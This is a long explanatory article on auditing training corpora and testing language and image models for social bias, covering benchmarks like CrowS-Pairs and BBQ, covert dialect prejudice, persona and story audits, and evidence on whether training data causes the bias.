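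The final score for a word is the smaller of two ratios. The first divides the word's frequency in sentences about a group by its average frequency across comparable groups. The second takes the sentences that contain both the word and the group, and divides the share with a given regard by one third, the average share for the three labels. A word therefore scores highly as a negative association only if it is both unusually common and unusually negative. For example, if a word is five times as common near one group as near the others, and 90 per cent of those sentences are negative, the ratios are 5 and 2.7, and the score is 2.7.

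Frequency alone mostly linked "Arab" to words such as "Palestinian" and "Egyptian", which reveal little about prejudice. When the researchers also took regard into account, the top negative words included "terrorist" and "bomb", and the top positive ones included "generosity" and "hospitality". The results for white people were less expected. More than 20 per cent of the sentences about them were negative, the highest share among the racial and ethnic groups, and the top negative words included "supremacist" and "racists".

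Writers in English often mention that someone is white only when race is already the subject, as in a report of a hate crime, and leave it out of stories about a white dentist or footballer. The classifier counts only sentences that use the word "white", so it misses people whose race goes unstated because writers treat white as the default. Its results therefore don't show that Common Crawl is most prejudiced against white people.

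Udagawa and colleagues also removed negative sentences until they made up at most 1 per cent of the sentences about each group. The chance of finding "supremacist" in a sentence about white people fell to 19 per cent of its earlier value, and the chance of finding "terrorist" in one about Arab people fell to 46 per cent. They did not train a model on the filtered text, so the experiment shows only a change in the text. The small models that labelled the sentences were trained on the judgements of Mixtral, a language model itself trained on web text, so their labels may reflect some of the prejudices the audit is meant to find.

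### Does the text mirror the world?

A skew in a corpus could accurately reflect the world. Most nurses in many countries are women, for example, and a corpus should show this too. Caliskan and colleagues found that the strength of the link between an occupation and female words in their word vectors closely followed the share of women in that occupation in the United States. Some psychologists argue more broadly that stereotypes spread because they capture something true about groups, while others reply that many are exaggerated or false.

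The dispute is hard to settle for traits like warmth or intelligence, because people disagree about how to measure them. Age is easier to measure, and Guilbeault and colleagues used it to compare online portrayals of women and men with reality. According to the US census, there has been no clear age difference between women and men at work since 2009.

The researchers examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. For a large part of the collection, they searched Google for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and paid people to judge the sex and age of each face. Women looked younger than men on average. The judges' own prejudice could have explained this, so the researchers also used photographs of celebrities whose birth dates are public. In these photographs, the women were 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb, 3.3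 years younger on Wikipedia and 5.4 years younger in Google's images.

For text, they tested nine language models, ranging from early word vectors to GPT-4. Building on the method Caliskan and colleagues used, they placed each category on a scale from female to male and another from young to old, based on how similar it was to words or sentences at each end. In GPT-2 Large, the two scales had a correlation of 0.87. Categories such as "intern" were towards the young and female ends, and "chairman of the board" was towards the old and male ends. The correlation measures how consistently the associations go together, not the size of the age gap between women and men. The other eight models showed the same pattern.

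The comparison with the census is central to the argument but is also its coarsest part. The census does not publish age by sex for individual occupations, so Guilbeault and colleagues had to group 867 occupations into five industries. Men were older than women in Google's images for all five industries, but women were actually older in sales, services and production in every census year they examined. The images therefore reversed the real age difference in those three industries. The age gap in the images was also larger for occupations with higher status and pay, although these correlations were weak (about 0.1).

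Next, 459 people from a nationally representative American sample took part in an experiment. A control group searched Google for pictures of things like apples and guitars. The others searched for pictures of occupations, uploaded one for each, and estimated the average age of people in that job. Those who uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.5 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man for the same occupation.

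Part of that gap reflected people's existing beliefs. The control group guessed that workers were about two years younger in jobs they thought of as female. When the researchers allowed for such beliefs, the gap was 0.84 years wider among those who had searched for occupations. That effect is modest, but it came from a single session with a search engine. Participants' ideas about hiring followed a similar pattern. In the control group, the more male an occupation seemed to participants, the older their ideal recruit was.

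In the last part of the study, researchers had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini, in June 2024) write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. It made women 1.6 years younger than men, with about 0.9 years less experience and more recent graduation dates. The researchers then had ChatGPT score every résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and age helped men more than women, so older men scored highest. Among young applicants, however, women scored higher than men, so a test limited to recent graduates would have found a bias in favor of women.

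Guilbeault and colleagues say that both the search engine and ChatGPT amplify the bias. They show that the search engine passes it on to searchers' beliefs and that ChatGPT passes it on to applicants' scores. Showing amplification in the narrower sense, where a model has a stronger skew than its training data, would require measuring the age gap in ChatGPT's training text, which nobody outside OpenAI can do. The 1.6-year gap is smaller than any of the gaps among celebrities.

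The study is compatible with the idea that stereotypes can be accurate. The associations in GPT-2 Large helped predict real age differences between occupations, so the text contained true information as well as a distortion. The celebrity photographs may even be accurate, because film studios do prefer young actresses. They become misleading when a model or a person uses them as evidence about accountants. An auditor should therefore ask which population a skew describes before deciding whether it is false.

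Judging an individual by a group average can be unfair even when the average is accurate. Suppose women in some occupation were, on average, 1.6 years younger than men. Applicants for one job can differ in age by 40 years, so knowing an applicant's sex would reveal almost nothing about her age or experience. A program that assumed women had less experience on that basis would be wrong about many of them, when it could have used their work histories instead.

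### When the corpus is secret

Outsiders could audit LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images, because its makers had released it. Most leading developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to study the sources it probably came from.

Common Crawl is the obvious place to begin. Hugging Face's *The April 2026 web, by the numbers* describes how anyone can search the index of a crawl by language or site without downloading it. A count across all 2.19 billion pages takes a few minutes and costs a few cents. The index also gives each page's position in the archive, so an auditor can draw a sample and read it. For news, *Infini-News* (2026) offers a searchable collection of 1.3 billion articles from Common Crawl. Some gaps are easy to see there, as English, Spanish and Russian each gain millions of articles a month while some small languages go months without any.

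A filtered public corpus, such as FineWeb-2 or the one for Olmo 3, is a closer substitute for an undisclosed training corpus than unfiltered web data is, because developers tend to remove the same kinds of page. A skew that appears in several filtered corpora is probably in the undisclosed one too. Its size there is unknown, since each developer picks its own filters and weights and may add licensed books or private data.

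Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. Companies have to name the large public datasets they used, describe the languages in the data, and give the names of their crawlers and the dates of crawling. They also have to list the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

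California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must cover, for example, the data's sources, the approximate number of data points, when the data were collected, and whether they include personal information or text written by AI.

Neither law requires a company to release the documents or report how many pages it kept from each site. With only a summary, auditors can't calculate PMI or tell whether a filter removed most of what a dialect's speakers wrote. The EU's list of domains is still useful, because auditors can look up those sites in Common Crawl, sample their pages and count associations in the unfiltered text.

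## Testing a model's answers for prejudice

An audit of the training text can show what a model might have learned about a group, but not what the model will write. Finding that out requires testing its answers, which outsiders can do even when the training text is secret. The results of the many available tests often seem to conflict, mainly because the tests measure different things.

### Comparing two sentences

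The simplest tests use pairs of sentences. CrowS-Pairs, which Nangia and colleagues published in 2020, has about 1,500 pairs in English. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype, and the other is nearly identical but mentions a different group. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability.

Take an invented pair, "The nurse finished her shift" and "The nurse finished his shift". Suppose that after "The nurse finished" a model gives "her" a probability of 0.4 and "his" 0.1, and that it then gives "shift" 0.3 in both cases. The two endings have probabilities of 0.12 and 0.03, so the model finds the first sentence four times as likely, and the pair counts as stereotyped. If the same thing happens in 900 of 1,500 pairs, the score is 60 per cent. A model with no preference would score about 50, give or take 2.5 points for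 chance. (The makers of CrowS-Pairs designed it for an older type of model that fills in blanks. Their scoring leaves out the words that differ, so that a group's name can't win just by being common.)

A model that picks at random also scores 50. StereoSet, another test of this kind, therefore adds a meaningless third option to check that the model picks sentences that make sense.

The score measures how often a model favours the stereotyped sentence, but not by how much. A model that rates every stereotyped sentence 1 per cent more likely than its counterpart scores 100, and so does one that rates them all a hundred times more likely. Opposite prejudices can also cancel out, producing a harmless-looking score of 50. The method suits base models because it requires no instructions. In *Taking a Step Back*, van der Wal (2026) used CrowS-Pairs to follow models through pretraining. The method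 is harder to use on commercial chatbots because companies often restrict access to the probabilities. Even with access, a preference between two ready-made sentences is weak evidence of what a chatbot will write for a user.

### Asking who did it

BBQ, which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, consists of multiple-choice questions about short scenes. An invented example in the same style is "A 24-year-old and a 71-year-old were installing a printer. Who needed help?" The scene doesn't include that information, so the right answer is "can't be determined". A longer version of each scene gives the answer, which sometimes goes against the stereotype. The short version tests whether a model relies on a stereotype when it lacks information, and the long version tests whether it still does so when the text contradicts the stereotype.

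Suppose a model answers 100 of the short questions. It answers "can't be determined" 80 times and names someone 20 times, and 15 of those 20 answers fit the stereotype. BBQ first scores how far the 20 answers lean toward the stereotype, on a scale from −1 to 1: 2 × 15/20 − 1 = 0.5. It then multiplies this by 0.2, the share of all answers that wrongly name someone, for a final score of 0.1. A low score can therefore mean that the model has no stereotype about age and printers, or that it has a strong one but has learned to decline this type of question.

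### Changing only the dialect

A matched test gives a model two inputs that differ in a single cue and compares the results. The cue is often a name, as in the earlier test of ChatGPT's résumés, but a name that suggests someone's race may also suggest their age or class. Dialect is another possible cue. It can expose covert bias, which is prejudice that appears only in how a model treats people when something hints at their group. Overt bias is prejudice about a group that the text names.

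The founding study of covert dialect bias in language models is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, published in Nature by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues in 2024. They adapted a sociolinguistics experiment in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, also called African American Language, and their translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

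The researchers put the dialect and standard versions of each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of various adjectives coming next. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.02 after the dialect version and 0.01 after the standard one, the model associates the dialect with laziness. They averaged the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities over all the tweets and several wordings of the prompt. The results were similar for unrelated tweets in the two dialects, which they also tested because people who speak differently often talk about different things too.

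The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies that since 1933 has asked Americans to pick the words that best describe various ethnic groups. The team tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The words the models linked to African American English were closest to those Americans chose for Black people in 1933, and were on average even more negative. When the prompt named African Americans, the words were much more positive. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study, lists the top words for each model. For GPT-4, the overt ones, given when the prompt named African Americans, were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The covert ones, linked to the dialect, were "suspicious", "aggressive",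 "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text with random errors. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could fully explain the results. A single feature of African American English, such as "finna" for "about to", was enough to evoke the stereotypes, and tweets with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

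The prejudice also affected decisions. When the researchers had the models match speakers to jobs, the jobs least associated with the dialect included psychologist, professor and economist, and those most associated with it included cook, soldier and guard. In imaginary trials where a single tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of dialect speakers and 22.8 per cent of standard English speakers. The researchers compared only the probabilities of the possible verdicts, so a model could not respond that the tweet was insufficient evidence. The gaps between the two groups are therefore better evidence of prejudice than the rates themselves, which don't predict how a chatbot would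 respond to a real case.

Larger models understood the dialect better and showed less overt prejudice, but more covert prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had been post-trained with human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the overt adjectives rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The favourability of the covert adjectives went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be chance. In their discussion, they write that models trained with human feedback have stronger covert prejudice, but this comparison found no significant difference in its strength, only a wider gap between the overt and covert results. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, which may differ in other ways.

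### Dialect bias in newer models

Those models are now old, but later studies have found the same kind of prejudice in newer ones. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the standard versions more favourably on average, even when they saw one tweet at a time.

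The gaps generally widened when the models saw both versions together. The researchers measured each gap as the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences, a scale on which 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. DeepSeek-V3's gaps grew by 52 per cent on average, and nearly all of them became large. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show this increase. A program that ranks job applicants compares them with each other, so a test that rates one text at a time could underestimate its bias.

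In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Bui, Holtermann and colleagues tested ten models on 350 Wikipedia passages in seven dialects, such as Bavarian. They gave GPT-5 Mini two writers, one of whom used dialect, and had it send one to recruiters for jobs like psychiatrist and the other to recruiters for jobs like farmworker. It sent the dialect writer to the job requiring less education about 95 times in 100, a bias score of 0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. In tasks of this kind, 22 comparisons between larger and smaller models from the same family showed a significant difference, and the larger model was more biased in all of them.

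Both teams found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, whereas Hofmann and colleagues found that naming African Americans made the earlier models' answers more positive. These results may be compatible, because developers train models not to insult racial groups but may have paid less attention to labels such as "Bavarian" or "African American Vernacular English".

The size of the bias varies widely between models. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) asked three models whether the writer of a sentence was a software engineer or a janitor. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose janitor for 14 of 15 sentences in African American English and for 8 of the 15 standard versions. Llama 3.2 chose janitor for 3 and 1, and Phi-4 Mini for 2 and 2. Fifteen pairs are too few to estimate the size of a gap precisely,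 but they show that a result for one model may not hold for another.

### Letting the model write

People mostly use chatbots to write things, not to choose between two sentences. In open-ended tests, researchers therefore ask a model for a piece of writing and look for patterns across thousands of responses. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata, 2025) introduced DebateBias-8K, which uses debates. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) used short stories, and *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used personas, which are profiles of invented people.

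| Test | Models | Languages | Responses | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeed and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Llama 3 70B | 7 | 100,800 debates from 8,400 prompts | Equal shares for five groups |
| Le Jeune and colleagues | 23 models from 10 companies | 10 | More than 650,000 stories | The models' other stories |
| van der Linden and colleagues | GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral-medium | English only | About 1.27 million personas in 41 occupations | US labour statistics |

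(Van der Linden and colleagues give a total of over 1.5 million personas, but the numbers they state for each model and occupation add up to 1.27 million.)

In DebateBias-8K, two invented experts argue about terrorism, religion, women's rights or economic development. The model has to pick a "modern group" and a "stereotyped group" from a list of Westerners, Arabs, South Asians, Indians and Africans. In English debates about terrorism, the models chose Arabs as the stereotyped group 89 to 99.5 per cent of the time. In debates about development, GPT-4o chose Africans as the stereotyped group 58.4 per cent of the time in English and 77.3 per cent of the time in Nigerian Pidgin.

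Those percentages are high partly because the prompt requires the model to cast some group as the stereotyped one. The test therefore measures which group the model picks, not how often it would stereotype anyone unprompted. The results are also more mixed than Saeed and colleagues suggest when they conclude that bias grows sharply in languages with less training text. In the terrorism debates, all four models chose Arabs slightly less often in Pidgin than in English. The researchers also cite a twentyfold rise in stereotyping of Africans between English and Swahili, but the matching figures, 3.2 and 65.1 per cent, are for how often GPT-4o cast Africans as the *modern* group.

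StereoTales has models write stories without requiring a stereotype. Each prompt gives one fact about the main character, such as a low income, and a situation, such as looking for a job, and the model makes up the rest. The researchers then looked for traits that appeared together at least twice as often as chance would predict (a PMI of at least 1). They found 784 such associations across all languages combined, many of them harmless, such as farmers living in the countryside. A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom rated the associations, 118 of which met the researchers' threshold for harm.

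Even the best models produced 20 to 30 of the harmful associations. All 23 models gave low-income characters little education, and 10 made a disproportionate share of rich characters Jewish. The panel rated the associations for harm, not accuracy, and income and education are linked in real life too. British raters may also have missed associations that would offend people reading the stories in Hindi or Arabic.

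The persona audit used one prompt, asking for a profile of someone in a given occupation in the United States. Compared with the real workforce, the profiles included too few white workers (by 31 percentage points on average) and Black workers (by 9), and too many Hispanic workers (by 17) and Asian workers (by 12). In Gemini's profiles, 99.9 per cent of housekeepers were Hispanic. The shortfall for Black workers is large relative to their share of the workforce, and they were almost absent from many occupations.

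The models' personas also varied much less than real workers do. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek gave every persona the same gender, and so did Mistral. The earlier program that wrote "she" for every nurse showed a similar lack of variety, though these personas are compared with the workforce rather than the training text.

In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the default gender was the opposite of the real majority, usually because the model made most workers in a male-dominated job women. Gemini made 85 per cent of software developers women, compared with 20 per cent in the workforce. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that developers' attempts to increase diversity went too far. Gemini would have done well here on a test that measured only whether women were underrepresented.

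The three studies are strong evidence that stereotypes in free writing are common across different companies' models. But the studies would catch different faults. If a model made every character in every story a woman, StereoTales would find no link between women and any job, because nursing stories would have no more women than the rest. The persona audit would catch this fault, but it has no reference figures for traits like religion, and because its prompts are in English, it can't show what happens in other languages.

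### Good scores and stereotyped stories

Le Jeune and colleagues argue that recent models do so well on the well-known older tests that the tests can no longer be used to tell them apart. A model can do this and still stereotype in stories, partly because BBQ lets it answer that it doesn't know who needed help with the printer. A story about a nurse needs a character, so the model has to fill in the details.

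Models can recognize stereotypes and still produce them. Le Jeune and colleagues had the 23 models rate the associations for harm, and their ratings broadly agreed with the human panel's, but every model had produced associations that it rated as harmful. Post-training may miss patterns like these if it rewards answers one at a time. The older tests have also been public for years, so developers may have trained models on the questions or on similar ones.

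### Why results shift

A stereotype can change with the language of the prompt. In debates about religion, Llama 3 70B chose Arabs for the stereotyped role 94.8 per cent of the time in English, but in Hindi it chose Indians 62.1 per cent of the time. Le Jeune and colleagues found that harmful associations tended to be specific to a language or region. Testing only in English would miss the associations specific to other languages.

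Translating an English test is not enough to measure bias in another language. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, reviewed 106 papers on bias in other languages and found that stereotypes often don't carry over. English tests leave out caste, for example, which matters a great deal in India. Grammar can also interfere with the comparison. "My sister is tired" and "My brother is tired" differ by one word, but the French versions, "Ma sœur est fatiguée" and "Mon frère est fatigué", differ by three, so any difference in the probabilities a model gives them could come from the extra changes rather than from bias. Finnish pronouns don't distinguish "he" from "she", so English sentences that differ only in that word become identical when translated.

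Small changes in an English prompt can also affect how biased a model's answers are. Ullasci and colleagues told models to reason step by step about whether they were judging what a person said or how the person said it. Another language model then scored the bias in the answers from 1 to 10. With this instruction, the gap in scores between the dialects fell from 2.03 to 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but rose from 1.19 to 1.95 for Llama 3.2.

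Results also vary by chance from one attempt to the next. If a model gives a stereotyped answer 60 per cent of the time, a tester who asks 20 times could easily get any figure from about 40 to 80 per cent. Asking 1,000 times narrows the range to about 57 to 63 per cent. But more attempts only make the result more precise for that prompt. The persona audit has up to 10,000 responses for each model and occupation, but a different wording of the prompt might have produced different workers.

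Van der Wal treats bias as something tests can only measure indirectly, and borrows checks from psychology, such as whether a test gives the same result when repeated and whether two versions of it agree.

### A short protocol

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model to rank applications for nursing jobs. A reasonable test would go as follows.

1. State the harm. Here, it is that a qualified nurse misses out on an interview because of a name or a way of writing. A CrowS-Pairs score does not measure that.
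2. Choose the reference. Two applications with the same content should get the same rank, so the reference is equal treatment. For a tool that illustrates recruitment brochures, it might instead be the actual workforce.
3. Vary one cue at a time. Use real applications, change only the name or dialect, and have people who speak the dialect check that the meaning is the same. Include some pairs with random typing errors, to separate prejudice against a dialect from a dislike of mistakes.
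4. Repeat. Use many applications and several wordings of the instructions, run each more than once, and swap the order of the two versions.
5. Report the uncertainty. Give the size of the gap with a margin of error, and calculate the margin from the number of different applications, because repeated runs of one application are not independent evidence. Show the spread as well as the average, since a model that favours men in half the pairs and women in the other half can have an average gap of zero.
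6. Test the real use. If the hospital will rank applicants side by side, the test should too, with the same model version, system instructions and retrieved documents, and in every language that applicants use. Repeat it whenever one of these changes.

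## Showing that the training data caused the prejudice

If an audit finds that a corpus links nurses with women, and a test finds the same link in a model trained on it, the corpus is a plausible cause but not a proven one. The model could have picked up the link during post-training, or the test might give the same result for a model that was never trained on the corpus. Claiming that the text caused the prejudice means claiming that different text would have produced a less prejudiced model.

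Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a small language model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and the Brontë sisters. They then searched the model's internal activity for 11 themes, such as marriage, class and duty, and found features that responded to them, most clearly to gender and family. But they had picked themes they knew ran through the novels, and they trained no comparison model on other books, so they couldn't check whether a model trained on sea stories, for example, would also have features for men, women and families.

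Researchers have come closer to showing that training data causes a model's skews by predicting the skews from counts in the data, tracking them as they form during training, and training the same kind of model on different data.

### Predicting bias from counts

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt at prediction, and it studied a collection of about 400 million captioned images from Common Crawl. This collection or similar ones were used to train CLIP models, which score how well an image matches a piece of text, and Stable Diffusion models, which generate images from text.

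The researchers first ran a program that drew a box around each of the 276,824,258 people it detected. They dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because nobody could label gender reliably in them, and kept 199.9 million. Three existing models that can read images then labelled the apparent gender of the people in 3 million of these boxes. The researchers took 100,000 examples on which the models agreed, though for some pictures of mixed groups they accepted agreement between two of the three. They used most of these examples to train a classifier, which labelled the remaining boxes. They built a classifier for apparent race in a similar way.

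One person checked a sample of 200 images and found the boxes correct in 82.5 per cent. Two others labelled 648 images by hand to check the classifiers. The gender classifier never labelled a man as a woman or the reverse, though it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when the human checkers saw no clear sign. Race was harder to classify. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the classifier and the checkers was 0.638, and agreement between the checkers themselves was only 0.654.

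Men made up 42 per cent of the labelled boxes and women 35 per cent, with the rest mixed or unclear. Among images whose captions contained a crime word, the share of people who looked Middle Eastern was about three times its usual level, and the share who looked Black was 51 per cent higher than usual.

To test whether such skews carry over into models, Girrbach and colleagues took 2,261 words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions that contained it, kept the images that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured whether CLIP matched the word more closely to pictures of women or of men. With Stable Diffusion, they generated 100 pictures per category and counted the women.

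A straight line fitted to the results predicted 57 to 71 per cent of the variation in CLIP's gender bias, depending on the test pictures, and about 64 per cent for Stable Diffusion. The researchers summarise this as 60 to 70 per cent.

That percentage (the R² of the line) measures how well the counts predict differences in the model's bias between words. Predicting each word's bias from the counts, instead of guessing the average every time, cuts the total squared error by 64 per cent. It doesn't follow that the data supplied 64 per cent of the prejudice in any one picture, or that balancing the captions would remove that much. The line would also fit perfectly if the model doubled every skew in its data, so a good fit doesn't rule out a great deal of amplification.

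Some of the remaining third probably comes from indirect links, as when a word becomes associated with a gender through other words that often appear near it. Labelling errors must account for some of it too. The relationship isn't quite a straight line, but fitting a curve explained only one to three percentage points more. The team couldn't draw any conclusion about race because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white.

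The result is much better evidence than a single matching stereotype, since coincidence can't explain a match across thousands of words, but it is still a correlation. The Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of a larger collection, so the counts are only a proxy for their training data. For text models, *How far can bias go?* (2024) reports a similar match between the gender balance of occupations in Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, and in the output of OLMo 7B, a base model trained on it.

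### Does the model exaggerate its data?

Claims that models amplify bias often compare their output with the real workforce, when they should compare it with the training data. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) uses "amplification" for the gap between a model's pictures and the American workforce. For example, 92 per cent of real hair stylists are women, but only 31 per cent of those drawn by a version of Stable Diffusion are. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) also uses labour statistics, and finds that a model called Gen-4 exaggerates the skew in the American workforce by about 44 per cent while two others reduce it. Van der Linden and colleagues likewise found that their written personas exaggerated the real gender divide between occupations. These comparisons are useful for describing the output, but they don't show whether a model exaggerated what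 it had learned. If 31 per cent of the hair stylists in Stable Diffusion's training pictures were women, for instance, the model simply matched the proportion in its data.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, did compare Stable Diffusion with its training pictures, for 62 occupations. If *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* the percentage in the training pictures, their measure of amplification is:

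A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

For engineers, 25 per cent of the training pictures and 10 per cent of the generated ones showed women, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average value of A was 12.57 points across all occupations where both sets leaned towards the same gender.

Much of that gap came from the way people write captions. The researchers' prompts asked for "an engineer" without stating a gender, but more than half of the training captions stated one. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, and captions gave it for 68 per cent of the female mechanics and 30 per cent of the male ones. Among the engineers whose captions gave no gender, only 10 per cent were women, the same share as in the generated pictures, so on a like-for-like comparison the model hadn't amplified the skew for engineers.

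When Seshadri and colleagues left out captions that stated a gender, the average amplification fell to 8.66 points. It fell to 4.35 when they also chose the captions most similar to their prompts. The remaining amplification could be real, or it could come from other differences between the captions and prompts that they didn't account for.

The same problem can mislead someone auditing text. The share of women among all the nurses in a corpus may differ a lot from their share in sentences that resemble the user's question, and the second figure is closer to what the model learns to predict. Girrbach and colleagues counted every caption that contained a word, including captions that stated a gender. This may be one reason their line didn't fit better.

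### Watching bias form

A finished model shows only the end result of training, but some developers also publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, most of them from the open model families OLMo 2 and Pythia. It used CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, the tests that measure how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its counterpart.

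The scores rose very early in pretraining. For the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), they rose most steeply within the first 130,000 of 1.9 million steps, or 6.82 per cent of pretraining. The table shows this model's CrowS-Pairs scores. Mid-training is a shorter stage, on other text, between pretraining and post-training.

| Point in training | All pairs (%) | Gender (%) | Religion (%) |
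|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1 | 56.9 | 20.7 |
| 0.5% of pretraining | 54.9 | 59.7 | 34.2 |
| 6.8% of pretraining | 58.1 | 63.4 | 43.2 |
| End of pretraining | 59.7 | 64.7 | 43.2 |
| End of mid-training | 59.7 | 62.2 | 43.2 |
| End of post-training | 59.7 | 65.6 | 44.1 |

The model's bias scores rose during pretraining, and almost two thirds of that rise happened in the first 0.5% of training. The model was learning basic English at the same time, and its scores on an ordinary language test also rose.

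The first row of the table shows that an untrained model, which has learned nothing about women or religion, scores 56.9 per cent on gender and 20.7 per cent on religion. It gives nearly every token the same probability, so which of the two sentences it favours probably depends on how they split into tokens. A score of 50 is therefore not a reliable baseline. Training raised this model's gender score by about 8 points, although the final score was about 15 points above 50. Its religion score more than doubled, a large move towards the stereotypes, but ended below 50 and would be mistaken for an absence of prejudice.

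Yahia and colleagues then tested whether the model's preference for stereotypes was linked to its training text. One of their sentence pairs says that Italy is full of either "lazy" or "diligent" people. Using a sample of the pretraining corpus, they calculated the PMI of "Italy" with each adjective (how much more often the two words occur within 40 words of each other than chance would predict) and subtracted one from the other. They did the same for the other pairs. They then checked whether the model favoured the stereotype more strongly in pairs where the PMI difference also favoured it more, after allowing for word frequency and sentence length.

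The correlation was absent before training. It was statistically significant from step 2,000 onwards in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, and in OLMo 2 it then stayed fairly stable through post-training. Its absence before training rules out one alternative explanation for a match between text and model, that the test would have given the same result for any model. Its early appearance also shows that the preference originated in pretraining.

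The timing doesn't show which pages caused the prejudice. The researchers also followed ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the text, and the scores of all ten rose early. The early rise therefore doesn't mean that the most prejudiced pages came first. It happens because common word patterns are among the first things a model learns.

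Mid-training and post-training changed the overall score very little, though scores in some categories shifted. The researchers also tested whether post-training had rebuilt the stereotypes internally. They scrambled a model's internal representation of the group word, such as "Italy", then restored its internal values one place at a time to see where the preference came back. Values from the base model restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as the post-trained model's own values did, and vice versa. This held for small models from three families.

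### Changing the data

The most direct test of cause is to train the same kind of model on different text. Yahia and colleagues could run this test without training the models themselves because another project, DataDecide, had already trained models with 1 billion parameters on 25 data recipes, using the same design and amount of training. Some recipes leave out a source, some mix two corpora, and others keep only the pages that a quality classifier ranks highest.

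| Change to the data | CrowS-Pairs (%) | StereoSet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Reddit from Dolma | 56.17 → 56.29 | 60.97 → 60.40 |
| Remove Flan, a set of instructions and answers, from Dolma | 56.17 → 55.28 | 60.97 → 61.40 |
| Keep the top 10% of a mix of Falcon and Common Crawl text | 56.05 → 59.75 | 61.68 → 63.68 |
| Keep the top 10% of DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus | 59.15 → 57.30 | 61.92 → 62.92 |
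| Keep the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline for educational value | 59.15 → 52.00 | 61.92 → 59.97 |

Removing Reddit, which is often suspected of causing bias, barely changed the overall scores. The gender scores moved closer to 50 on both tests, while the race score rose on one and fell on the other. The same quality classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points in one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 in another, but it raised the StereoSet score in both.

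Mixing corpora gave no clear trend either. A model trained only on Dolma had a StereoSet score of 60.97 and one trained only on DCLM-Baseline had a score of 61.92, but a model trained on a mixture that was three-quarters DCLM-Baseline scored 63.49.

Any explanation of these changes has to account for how much the scores vary by chance. The ten Pythia models with different seeds were trained on the same text, yet their CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.84 to 52.77, with a standard deviation of 1.21 points. On StereoSet, the standard deviation was 0.84 points. Differences within a single category could be much larger. For physical appearance, which has only 72 pairs, the scores spanned 19.44 points.

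The difference between two models' scores varies more than either score alone. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.21, the difference has one of 1.21 × √2, or about 1.7, so chance alone will often produce a gap of 2 points and occasionally one of 3.4. These figures are rough because the Pythia models are smaller than the ones in the recipe experiment, each of which the researchers tested with only one seed. The drop of 1.85 points from the quality filter could easily be chance, and even the rise of 3.70 is only just outside the usual range. The reported reversal between the two corpora is therefore weak evidence that the filter works differently in each.

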